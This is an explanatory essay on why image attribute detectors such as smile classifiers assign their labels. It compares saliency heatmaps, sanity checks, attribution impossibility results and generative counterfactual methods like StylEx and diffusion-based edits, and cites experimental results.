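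That may be too strong. People can learn to see things they have no words for, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could recognise them. It also suggests possible reasons why they can't, such as limited visual acuity or trouble grasping fine detail spread across a whole image, though neither limit looks easy to overcome with training. Some of the patterns may also be less foreign to people than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds non-robust features that look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with patterns that belong to robust ones. If the invisible change to a smiling face were a very faint version of a straighter mouth, "the mouth" would be a fair answer. The same paper also allows for features that are artifacts of the image collection,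 and those would have no such translation.

An engineer can also give a limited answer without naming the pattern, by reporting that the label depends on faint detail spread across the image and that straightening the mouth makes no difference. This answers the question "why is the label 'smiling', if the mouth is what counts?" and warns the user that compressing or resizing the picture might change the label. It doesn't explain why this photograph has the pattern and another lacks it.

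The alternative is to change the detector. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered pictures with their correct labels, makes it less likely to use fragile features. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to eight grey levels, Crawford and colleagues' network labelled 0.7% of pictures correctly before such training and 61.6% after it. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 94.1% to 87.8%.

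Altmeyer and colleagues go further by generating counterfactuals during training and penalising the network when these differ from real examples of the target class. In the handwritten-digit examples they show, counterfactuals for the network trained this way are recognisable as digits, unlike those for an ordinary network. The measured gain on digits was small, though. Counterfactuals were about 6% closer to real examples on one measure, and the result on the other was too noisy to tell. Gains were often larger on tables and simple artificial data, which made up most of their datasets, so the method is still unproven on photographs of faces.

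Retraining produces a different detector, so explaining the new one does not help someone who wants to know why the old one rejected their passport photograph.

### What an answer has to do

A satisfactory answer to "why this label?" has to be true of the detector. It has to be contrastive, citing something that differs between the case at hand and the case the asker has in mind. And it has to state the difference in variables that the asker understands, and in few enough of them to take in. Each can fail while the other two hold:

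| Answer to "why did this face get the label 'smiling' when that one did not?" | True of the detector | Contrastive | In variables the asker understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mouth curves upwards", from someone who has only looked at the picture | unknown | yes, if the other mouth is straight | yes |
| "The picture contains a face" | yes | no, since both do | yes |
| "These 120,000 inputs were each about 0.0008 higher or lower than they needed to be" | yes | yes | no |
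| "Lowering the cheeks and changing nothing else turns the label to 'not smiling', and the other face has low cheeks", from someone who has tested it | yes | yes | yes |

An answer that is false but otherwise good looks the same as a true one, so only testing the detector can reveal the problem. Anyone can see at once that an invisible change to the photograph fails as an answer.

The other two requirements depend on the person asking. A neuron that responds to raised cheeks may be a good variable for the engineer but mean nothing to the person in the photograph. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should represent the person's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in it. Two people asking about the same label can therefore need different answers, both true. If a detector depends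 on patterns nobody can see, there may be no answer that meets all three requirements. In that case, an engineer who explains the label with a simple sentence about the mouth has made the explanation up.

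## Answers that point to image regions

One way to explain why a detector assigned a label is to point to part of the image, and researchers who build attribute detectors often do this with heatmaps. *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition via Hierarchical Cross-Modality HyperGraph Learning* (2025), for example, presents heatmaps of pedestrians as a demonstration of "strong interpretability". Whether heatmaps deserve that description depends on how a method calculates which regions mattered to the score and on what the viewer wants to know.

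### Heatmaps from the gradient

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of the score, so a pixel gets a bright colour if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) traces the method to work by Simonyan and colleagues in 2014.

Fong and Vedaldi found a flaw in it by considering a linear detector, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose the detector gives three pixels weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a score above 0 means "smiling".

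| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Image B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Gradient for A | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient for B | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Weight × pixel for A | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Weight × pixel for B | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The gradient of a linear detector is its list of weights, so the gradient heatmap is the same for every image, even when one is labeled "smiling" and another is not. The heatmap correctly shows how a small change to a pixel would affect the detector's score, but it can't explain why the two images got different labels.

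Multiplying each weight by its pixel's value works better. Pixel 1 adds 1.8 to the score of image A, and pixel 2 subtracts 0.9 from the score of image B. Fong and Vedaldi derive this product by asking how the score changes as pixels fade towards zero. But a pixel value of zero usually means black, so the product for a black pixel is zero however large its weight. The dark gap in an open mouth would stay uncoloured even if the detector depended on it.

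Deep networks are not linear, so their gradients do vary between images. Fong and Vedaldi argue that this reduces the problem without removing it, which may be why gradient heatmaps often highlight irrelevant regions. In *Thermodynamics-inspired explanations of artificial intelligence*, an attribute detector's gradient heatmaps for "Eyeglasses" and "Male" included many irrelevant pixels.

Later methods try to produce cleaner maps. Integrated Gradients fades the photograph in from a blank image, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies them by the pixel values. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives sharper maps. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that still has a spatial layout. It weights each feature in that layer by its average effect on the score, adds up the results at each position and keeps only the positive totals.

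### Searching for a region to delete

Fong and Vedaldi's own method edits the photograph and runs the detector on the result. A mask m assigns each pixel u a number m(u) between 1 (leave it alone) and 0 (delete it). No edit removes a mouth from a photograph and leaves a natural picture behind, so they use three stand-ins for deletion:

- constant: m(u) · x₀(u) + (1 − m(u)) · μ₀, where x₀ is the photograph and μ₀ an average colour
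- noise: the same formula with a random value in place of μ₀
- blur: the lower m(u) is, the stronger the blur around that pixel

If Φ(x₀; m) is the edited photograph and f_c is the score for label c, the "deletion game" looks for a small region whose removal lowers the score:

minimise over m:  λ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The first term charges a price λ for each deleted pixel. The "preservation game" looks for a small region that keeps the score high when the rest is gone:

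minimise over m:  λ Σ_u m(u) − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Here is the deletion game for image A, with black as the fill and λ = 0.5:

| Pixels deleted | Price | Remaining score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The best mask deletes only pixel 1. With λ = 0.1, it would also delete pixel 3, for a total of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for deleting pixel 1 alone. The size of the highlighted region therefore depends partly on λ, which the engineer chooses.

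The two games can also highlight different regions, because deletion tests for necessary evidence and preservation for sufficient evidence. If a detector follows the rule "mouth or cheeks", the deletion mask has to cover both, while the preservation mask has to keep only one.

A real photograph has too many possible masks to list, so the search starts with a circle in the centre and adjusts it in 300 small steps, using the gradient at each step.

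### Why the search finds artifacts

A search that can set the mask freely at every pixel has much the same freedom as an adversarial attack, and it often produces similar images. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's pictures, the search drew sharp shapes in the sky when it should have deleted a pole. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. The score fell in both cases because the edited picture was strange, so the mask was little help in explaining why the original got its label. Filling the masked area with a constant value or noise causes this problem more easily than blurring it, because those fills can create sharp contrasts.

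Fong and Vedaldi made two changes. The first is jitter: at each step the program shifts the photograph by a few pixels at random, and the search minimises the average score over these shifts. A pattern that depends on hitting exact pixels stops working after a shift, whereas a blurred mouth is still blurred. The second change is smoothness. The search sets a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, which the program enlarges and softens, and it pays a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring cells. The full objective is

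minimise over m:  λ₁ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ_u |∇m(u)|^β + average over shifts τ of f_c(Φ(x₀ shifted by τ; m))

where ∇m(u) measures how fast the mask changes around u, and β = 3 makes one large jump cost far more than several small ones.

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the masks depended on one kind of fill by simplifying them and applying them to 5,000 photographs with three fills. Scores fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. But the penalties made the method do poorly on very small objects, so it may be a bad choice for an attribute such as "wearing earrings".

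### What the masks revealed

One mask revealed an unintended association between spoons and chocolate sauce. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", it covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier. They looked through the training photographs for that label and found what seemed to be more spoons than jars.

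The same kind of check can show that a heatmap is wrong. Another method had highlighted a truck's rear bumper, but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on their own mask lowered the score sharply.

Masks for many photographs can also test a general claim. Fong and Vedaldi suspected that faces mattered more than feet in recognising animals, so they compared the mask values at the eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs of 76 kinds of animal. On average, the eyes mattered more for every kind, by a wide margin for tigers but only slightly for bison.

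### Where, but not what

Suppose a heatmap for the label "smiling" highlights only the mouth, and blurring the mouth changes the label. The detector might be responding to curved lips, visible teeth, an open mouth or lipstick. All four attributes are in the same region and blurring removes them all, so four different detectors could produce the same heatmap and pass the same test.

A more accurate heatmap would not solve this, because a heatmap shows how important each pixel was but not which property of the pixel was important. The property matters to users because a smile detector that responds to lipstick will miss most smiling men, while one that responds to teeth will miss closed-lip smiles.

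In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) criticizes heatmaps in general for showing where a model focuses but not what it detects there. The problem also occurs outside photography. *Signal or noise?* examines heatmaps for programs that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When a heatmap highlights the T wave, a hump that follows each beat, a doctor can't tell whether the program responded to the hump's height, shape or timing.

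Some attributes don't correspond to a particular region of an image. *Where is the Model Looking At?* (2020) presented heatmaps for the attributes of an aircraft. The heatmaps for "Engine" and "Swept Wing" highlighted the right parts, but the one for "Aspect Ratio" highlighted the tail. "Young" and "Oval Face" in CelebA pose the same difficulty, since neither is confined to a small patch of the face.

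A heatmap does still narrow the candidates. If only the mouth matters, the rule "raised cheeks" is out.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the detector

All of this assumes that the heatmap describes the detector. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption for several popular methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and made new heatmaps after each layer. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Either change removes what a network would normally learn about objects, so a heatmap that explains the network should change too.

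The networks tested were an image classifier with 1,000 categories and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially when layers were randomized, but guided backpropagation heatmaps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. The guided backpropagation heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network.

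Integrated Gradients heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had become random, but the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it, were scrambled almost immediately. The outline remained because the method multiplies by the pixel values. A person judging by eye could therefore mistake such a heatmap for a sensible explanation, even if the network had learned nothing.

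A heatmap that merely traces edges is especially misleading when experts also rely on edges. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* notes that the border of a skin lesion helps doctors diagnose melanoma, so such a heatmap may look like medical reasoning.

Passing the tests proves little. Replacing the three-pixel detector's weights with random ones changes its gradient completely, so the gradient passes, even though it is the same for every image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

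Failing a sanity check is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. It used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. When an image contains a single object, heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because nothing else is there.

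### What attribution provably cannot settle

Attribution methods divide the credit for a score among the inputs. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, including the widely used Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the score for this input and a baseline score, such as the score for a blank image. It is linear if, when one detector's score is the sum of two others' scores, the credits for that detector are the sums of the credits for the other two. For any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, a complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

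A detector with one input shows how completeness can cause this. Let t be the brightness of a patch of teeth, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 0.6 in the photograph. Two detectors both score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the photograph. The first detector's score rises steadily, while the second detector's score climbs to 2 at t = 0.3 and then falls. The credit for t has to be 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases. If the patch gets brighter, to t = 0.75, the first score rises to 1.25 and the second falls to 0.5. Someone who knows only that the credit for t is 1 can't tell whether brightening the patch will raise or lower the score.

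Running the detector at t = 0.75 would answer the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that, once a person has stated a concrete question, running the model many times can work better than elaborate attribution methods. The gradient would get this example right, since it is the slope at 0.6, but only for changes small enough that the slope stays the same. The theorem does not apply to Fong and Vedaldi's masks because they are not complete and linear, but this does not guarantee that the masks work.

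Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, and a computer checked the proof. It concerns rankings of features by importance when the features are correlated. For smiles, the argument goes like this:

1. Mouths and cheeks nearly always change together in the training photographs, so one training run can produce a detector that relies more on the mouth and another run one that relies more on the cheeks.
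2. A faithful ranking puts the mouth first for one detector and the cheeks first for the other.
3. A stable ranking is the same for both detectors.
4. A complete ranking (a different sense of "complete" from Bilodeau and colleagues') has to put one feature ahead of the other.

No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied.

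*Signal or noise?* found that heatmaps from models trained on the same heart recordings, but with different random seeds, had an average correlation of only 0.52. This variation is a bigger problem for someone who wants to learn from a heatmap what smiles look like in general than for someone asking about one finished detector, who needs that detector's own ranking.

### How heatmaps perform in recent tests

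The most careful recent comparison concerns a detector of fake product photographs. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, made heatmaps with 17 methods and blurred the regions of each picture in the order that each heatmap ranked them. They then compared the average fall in the score with the fall when a random map set the order. For photographs that an AI tool had partly edited, they also measured how well each heatmap overlapped the edited area, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of their results:

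| Heatmap | Extra fall, 200 edited photos | Extra fall, 60 fully generated photos | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (blur one patch at a time) | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Kuturin and colleagues' combined region method | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (unclear) | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| A blob in the centre of every picture | 0.037 (unclear) | −0.058 | 0.462 |
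| Random map | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

"Unclear" marks values that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Twelve of the 17 heatmaps beat the random map on edited photographs, and eight beat it on generated ones. No version of Grad-CAM beat it on either kind of image.

The central blob doesn't use the detector at all, yet it overlapped the edits about as well as the best heatmap, because edits tend to be near the centre of the image. Occlusion was far better than the blob at predicting what would change the detector's score, but far worse at overlapping the edits. A heatmap's overlap with the right object is therefore weak evidence that the heatmap describes the detector.

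The ranking also depended on the detector and on how regions were filled. An earlier version of the detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no heatmap beat the random one on that version. Filling regions with an average colour instead of blur also turned the region methods' advantage there into a disadvantage. Kuturin and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a faithful explanation, since beating a random map is only a minimum requirement.

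Grad-CAM did better on hand signs. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) removed pixels from 200 pictures of them. During the removal, the probability of the predicted sign averaged 0.081 when pixels were removed in the order Grad-CAM ranked them and 0.211 when they were removed in random order. The heatmaps also collapsed when the researchers randomised the network's weights, as they should. Grad-CAM may have done better here because a hand sign sits in one place, whereas traces of image generation can run through the whole picture. But each cell of the heatmap covered 16 × 16 pixels, too coarse to separate the fingers. In a photograph of a whole person, one cell could contain the entire mouth.

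Choosing a method therefore takes some testing, and the choice matters. *A comparative analysis of explainable AI (XAI) techniques* (Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues, 2026) found only marginal agreement between methods on which features were critical.

### When the place is enough

The best defence of heatmaps is that some questions can be answered by location alone. Suppose a "horse" detector depends on the corner of the picture where a photographer's watermark appears. That corner contains no horse, so an engineer can see that something is wrong without knowing which property of the watermark the detector responds to. The spoon beside the chocolate sauce is a similar case. Fel partly agrees, reporting that heatmaps were enough to identify biases in simple settings but helped users little in complex ones.

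Pointing to image regions works when the accidental cue and the real one are in different places. A heatmap could separate the ink around a skin lesion from the lesion itself, or the cheeks from the mouth, but it could not separate "furry" from "brown" when the same coat is both. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a vision-language model inspect Grad-CAM heatmaps and give scores from 0 to 5, taking into account how far the focus extends into the background. This check might well catch a detector that relies on a watermark, but a "furry" detector that responds to brown could get the top score.

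Heatmaps that highlight the background also need careful reading. *FireRescue* (2025) reports that an older detector's heatmaps were almost blank on the fire trucks it had missed and scattered over the background, and attributes the misses to this. But a weak response to a truck may only show that the detector missed it, not why.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes another trap, in which popular methods give importance to inputs that are unrelated to the label. Suppose a mouth pixel's brightness is a smile signal plus the room's lighting, and a wall pixel's brightness is the lighting alone. A good detector subtracts the wall from the mouth to cancel the lighting, so its gradient heatmap colours the wall as strongly as the mouth. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the detector has learned that smiling people stand in front of walls.

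A clean heatmap doesn't rule out an accidental cue either. The first detector that Kuturin and colleagues trained scored 0.9999 out of 1 at separating real photographs from generated ones, but the real photographs happened to be WebP files and the generated ones JPEGs. When they saved the generated pictures as WebP too, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had relied largely on the file format. Compression leaves traces all over a picture, so there is no particular region for a heatmap to highlight.

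## Answers that change the image

A heatmap for "smiling" can mark the mouth without showing whether curved lips, teeth or lipstick raised the score. If a detector labels the same face "smiling" with its teeth visible and "not smiling" with its teeth covered, the pair of pictures shows a viewer which property changed as well as where. The second picture is hard to make because a direct search over pixels for the closest image with a different label usually returns a change that nobody can see. Researchers therefore restrict the search to pictures that look like photographs.

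### Searching among realistic pictures

An image generator is a function G that turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture. Training adjusts G until its pictures resemble those in a large collection, such as photographs of faces. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, but a latent code may contain only 512. A search that adjusts those 512 numbers can widen a smile or darken the hair, but it can't easily change each pixel by a separately chosen fraction of a grey level.

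Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe about the simplest search of this kind:

1. Find the code z whose picture G(z) best matches the photograph.
2. Run the detector f on G(z) and compute how its score changes with each number in z.
3. Move z a small step η in the direction that raises the score: z ← z + η ∇f(G(z)). To lower the score, subtract instead.
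4. Stop when the detector's probability reaches a target. They used 0.75 for photographs that started below 0.5, and 0.25 for the others.

The search does not penalize distance from the original, but the result tends to stay close because the search starts there and stops as soon as it reaches the target.

A diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise in many small steps, allows a different approach. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, used one as a filter. Their search alters the photograph x directly, but the diffusion model adds some noise to the altered picture x′ and removes it again before the detector scores it. If F is this filter, the search minimises

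L(F(x′); y′) + λ d(x′, x)

where L is the usual penalty for not giving the wanted label y′, and d is the distance from the original. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture tends to vanish with the noise, so the search has to make changes that survive, such as a different mouth. The amount of noise has to be small, or the filter would also erase the person's features. For CelebA they used 5 steps out of 50.

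### StylEx

An ordinary generator is trained without the detector, so it may leave out the details that the detector depends on. To avoid this, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, trained a generator for each detector they wanted to explain. Their system, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a face generator in which individual numbers, called style coordinates, often control one visible property each.

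Training leaves the detector as it is and repeats these steps over many photographs:

1. A network called the encoder turns the photograph into a code, and the detector gives its output for the same photograph.
2. The generator receives both, converts them into style coordinates and redraws the photograph.
3. The generator pays a penalty if another network can tell that the redrawn picture isn't a real photograph, and a second penalty if it differs visibly from the original.
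4. It pays a further penalty if the detector's output has changed. If the detector gave 0.9 to the original and gives 0.5 to the redrawn picture, this penalty is 0.51. If both get 0.9, it is zero.

The last penalty forces the generator to keep small details that affect the label, such as signs of disease in a picture of a retina.

The program then looks for the coordinates that raise the score for a label such as "old". It takes pictures that the detector doesn't label "old", moves each coordinate up and down, redraws the pictures and records the change in the score. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect and sets aside the pictures that this coordinate strongly affected. It then repeats the search on the remaining pictures, so the next coordinate has to account for labels that the first did not.

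For one photograph, StylEx can show the effect of changing each coordinate alone, or it can change additional coordinates until the label flips. Combining changes matters for a detector that follows a rule like "mouth or cheeks", where no single change alters the label. In one example, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect on a plant-disease detector, but together they flipped its label.

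The coordinates have no names, so Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise them. Participants saw two animations of the same coordinate changing on different pictures, then chose which of two further animations showed the same change. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A separate test, on 1,000 pictures for each detector, measured how many labels flipped when the program changed up to ten coordinates.

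| Detector | People's accuracy, StylEx | People's accuracy, earlier method | Labels flipped, StylEx | Labels flipped, generator trained without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| Sick or healthy leaf | 92% | 91% | 91% | 58% |
| Cat or dog | 93% | 65% | 25% | 16% |
| Species of wild cat | not tested | not tested | 67% | 19% |
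| Retinal disease | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0% |

Training the generator with the detector made almost no difference for faces but a large one for retinas, where the generator trained without the detector produced only healthy retinas.

Other participants described each change in one to four words. In the answers on the *Explaining in Style* project page, all six people used the word "teeth" for one coordinate and "glasses" for another. They agreed less about how the glasses changed, with answers including "bigger glasses" and "eyeglasses become narrow". People shared at least one word for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, but for fewer than half of the earlier method's coordinates.

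These results are now mainly of historical interest because image generators have improved greatly since 2021. A replication of *Explaining in Style*, run at a lower resolution with 54 participants, broadly supported the paper's claims. It also found that image quality fell as more attributes changed at once.

Lang and Mosseri (2022) stress in *Introducing StylEx* that the method explains a classifier, not reality. If adding glasses lowers the score for "young", that shows how the detector behaves, which may only reflect who wore glasses in the training photographs.

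### High cheekbones and red cheeks

Jeanneret and colleagues used their filtered search on smile and age detectors trained on CelebA photographs, then looked through the edited pictures for patterns. The pictures suggested that a smile detector was using high cheekbones and red cheeks. To check, they gave the detector a photograph of an unsmiling person with high cheekbones. The detector labelled it "smiling", and red makeup on the cheeks raised the probability of that label further.

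They ran a similar test for age. Many of the edits that turned "young" into "old" had added a frown, so they photographed one person without a frown and then with one, against the same background. The label changed from "young" to "old".

An edit aimed at the label "smiling" may move the mouth slightly while raising the cheeks, and the generator may leave traces that affect the score. The photograph of the unsmiling person has no such traces. It is also a new case, so the detector's score for it could have contradicted the explanation.

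The photograph also eliminates two of the four simple rules that fitted the same training photographs. "Mouth" and "both" would have given an unsmiling face the label "not smiling". "Cheeks" and "either" are still possible. A photograph of a smile without high or red cheeks would separate them, but Jeanneret and colleagues don't report one.

The evidence is still thin because each test covers only one person. The cheekbone test also has no "before" picture, since a person can't lower their cheekbones, so some other feature of that face might have produced the label. The makeup and frown tests are better evidence because each compares the same person before and after one deliberate change.

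The wording of the finding is a separate problem. Wu and colleagues' two annotators applied "high cheekbones" almost at random. Telling someone that the detector "responds to high cheekbones" is therefore little help in predicting its labels, because two people would apply the term to different faces. This doesn't affect the photograph, its label or the pair of pictures that prompted the test, since a viewer can look at them without using the term.

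"Red cheeks" is a somewhat better term, as Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about rosy cheeks on 217 of 1,000 photographs. The makeup result suggests that the detector may respond to colour or shading on the cheek. If so, "high cheekbones" names only one of several causes, since a smile, cold weather and rouge could also affect the pattern. An engineer could report the finding more usefully by showing several pairs of pictures, or by replacing the term with a measurement, such as how red the cheeks are compared with the forehead.

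The distinction matters to the person in the photograph. Jeanneret and colleagues imagine a photo booth that rejects someone's passport picture and shows them what to fix. A person rejected for smiling can wipe off makeup if that caused the rejection, but if the cause was their bone structure, they have nothing to fix and the fault lies in the detector.

### Counting how often an attribute matters

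An edited photograph explains one label. To describe a detector's general behaviour, a tester can make the same edit to many faces and count how many labels change. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, did this for a detector of "attractive" faces trained on CelebA. For an attribute such as heavy makeup, they define two probabilities:

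necessity = P(label becomes "not attractive" after removing makeup | makeup present, label "attractive")

sufficiency = P(label becomes "attractive" after adding makeup | makeup absent, label "not attractive")

Only faces that meet the condition after the bar are counted. Suppose 60 faces have makeup and the label "attractive", and removing the makeup changes the label of 24. The necessity of makeup is then 24/60 = 0.4. If 70 faces have neither the makeup nor the label, and adding makeup changes the label of 21, its sufficiency is 21/70 = 0.3. "Sufficient" here means that a change is enough to flip the label, as in Amgoud and Cooper.

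Alipour and colleagues edited the faces with a small network that takes a latent code and a list of target attributes, and returns a new code. Training penalizes the network if an attribute classifier doesn't find the target attributes in the picture generated from the new code, and separately if the new code is far from the old one. They generated 200 faces, edited each for six attributes (blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness) and ran the detector on all the pictures. They scored edits in both directions, so they could measure the effect of adding baldness as well as removing it.

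Increasing makeup, blond hair or youth in an image was the most effective way to make the detector label it "attractive", and increasing baldness, moustache or maleness was the most likely to remove the label.

To check the method, the researchers replaced the detector with a logistic regression, which adds up attribute values using known weights and turns the total into a probability. Increasing maleness, moustache and baldness, which had negative weights, did most to remove the label, while increasing youth and heavy makeup, which had large positive weights, did most to produce it. The scores therefore recovered the main features of a known rule.

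This was a fairly easy test, however. The logistic regression got its attribute values from the same kind of classifier that had guided the editing network, so a mistake in recognising makeup could affect both the edits and the regression and go unnoticed. The known rule also depended only on the listed attributes, while a real detector may use others. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the counting works than that the edits change only the intended attributes.

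### Adding names to the changes

A viewer may misread an edited picture or miss part of the change. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore attach importance scores to theirs. They train a simple classifier g_a for each labelled attribute a, and compare its output for the original picture x and the edited one x′:

φ_a = g_a(x′) − g_a(x)

If the classifier gives lipstick a probability of 0.9 before the edit and 0.2 after it, the score for lipstick is −0.7. The average of these scores over 100 faces, with the signs adjusted for the direction of each edit, summarizes the detector. The detectors for youth, attractiveness and gender all associated makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows with "young", "attractive" and "female".

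These scores measure how much the picture changed, not how much each change affected the label. If the generator nearly always draws lipstick and eye makeup together, both will get high scores even if the detector depends only on the lipstick. A tester would have to change each one alone to find out which affects the label.

*Explaining in Diffusion*, which Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, starts with named attributes instead. A vision-language model lists the attributes that matter in a domain, with subtypes such as kinds of beard. A diffusion-based editor then applies each attribute to a set of photographs, and the attribute's influence is the size of the change in the classifier's average score. To save time, the search tries subtypes only for the most influential attributes. Adding a collar made the classifier much more likely to label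 an animal a dog, which the researchers suspect is because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training pictures.

In their user study on birds, participants chose the right attribute 88% of the time with this method, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The method also doesn't need a new generator for each detector. But it can only test attributes on the list, whereas StylEx can find a coordinate that nobody had thought of. Some newer image-editing agents revise their list as results come in.

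Most of these methods need the detector's gradients or many queries. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) describes a method that needs only a set of pictures and the detector's label for each. It teaches a text-to-image model one new "word" from the pictures labelled "smiling" and another from those labelled "not smiling". Redrawing a photograph with the other class's word gives the counterfactual. An outside customer could do this, but each word may also pick up other features that the pictures in its class share, whether or not the detector uses them.

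### Changes that nobody asked for

A generator may change several attributes at once. When Jeanneret and colleagues edited CelebA faces to flip the smile label, a separate classifier detected changes in 3.5 attributes on average. They then restored the original picture outside the regions that had changed most, which lowered the average to 2.9 and prevented unintended changes to the hairstyle. Some of the remaining changes are part of smiling, which can open the mouth and raise the cheeks. *MaskDiME* (2026) similarly confines edits with masks guided by the detector's gradients.

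Masks limit where a change happens but can't separate two changes in the same place, so a mask around the lips would still let the generator add lipstick and a smile together. StylEx's separate coordinates help when each controls only one property. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) adds a lock that makes the program use a different change for the next counterfactual. If removing a bow tie flips the label, the program must then leave the bow tie in place, and may find that removing a hat also flips it.

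Isolating one attribute can conflict with keeping the picture realistic. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others, so that changing one attribute also changes those that depend on it. With a graph in which smiling raises the cheeks, adding a smile would raise them too. The edited picture would show how the person would look if they smiled, but not whether the detector uses the mouth or the cheeks. Testing that requires changing one without the other, even if the face looks a little odd.

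### Changes that the generator cannot draw

If no edit flips the label, the detector may not depend on the attribute, or the generator may be unable to draw the change. The retinas in the StylEx experiment are a clear example of the second case. On more varied, ordinary photographs, Jeanneret and colleagues' search changed the label from "zebra" to "sorrel", a kind of horse, in only 47% of attempts with one distance measure and 81% with the other.

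Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, built a generator with a layer of named attributes that a user can switch on and off. Trained on CelebA, it made natural-looking smiles. But when the researchers asked it to add beards to women, a separate classifier detected beards in only 1.3% of the results, against 75% for an older method that pasted on unconvincing beards. The researchers count this as a strength, because their generator respects the attribute combinations in its data. But it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether a detector's label depends on a beard or on the person's gender, because testing that requires images of women with beards.

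The main remedy is to train the generator with the detector, as Lang and colleagues did. Before making any edit, a tester can also have the generator redraw the photograph unchanged and compare the detector's scores for the original and the copy. If the scores differ, the generator has lost or added something that affects the detector. Goldwasser and Hooker show faces whose hair, eyes or profile changed at this step. One of their edits also visibly shortened a person's hair, but none of their importance scores measured this because CelebA has no label for hair length.

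### Correlations from the training data

The most troublesome errors look like findings about the detector. Suppose an "attractive" detector depends only on how young a face looks, and a generator has learned from celebrity photographs that people with heavy makeup are usually young. A tester adds makeup to 100 faces labelled "not attractive". The generator also smooths the skin on 30 of them, and those 30 labels flip. The measured sufficiency of makeup is 0.3, but its true value is 0. Alipour and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the six attributes were independent, so their scores are open to this error. They acknowledge that their method doesn't effectively separate the attributes' effects.

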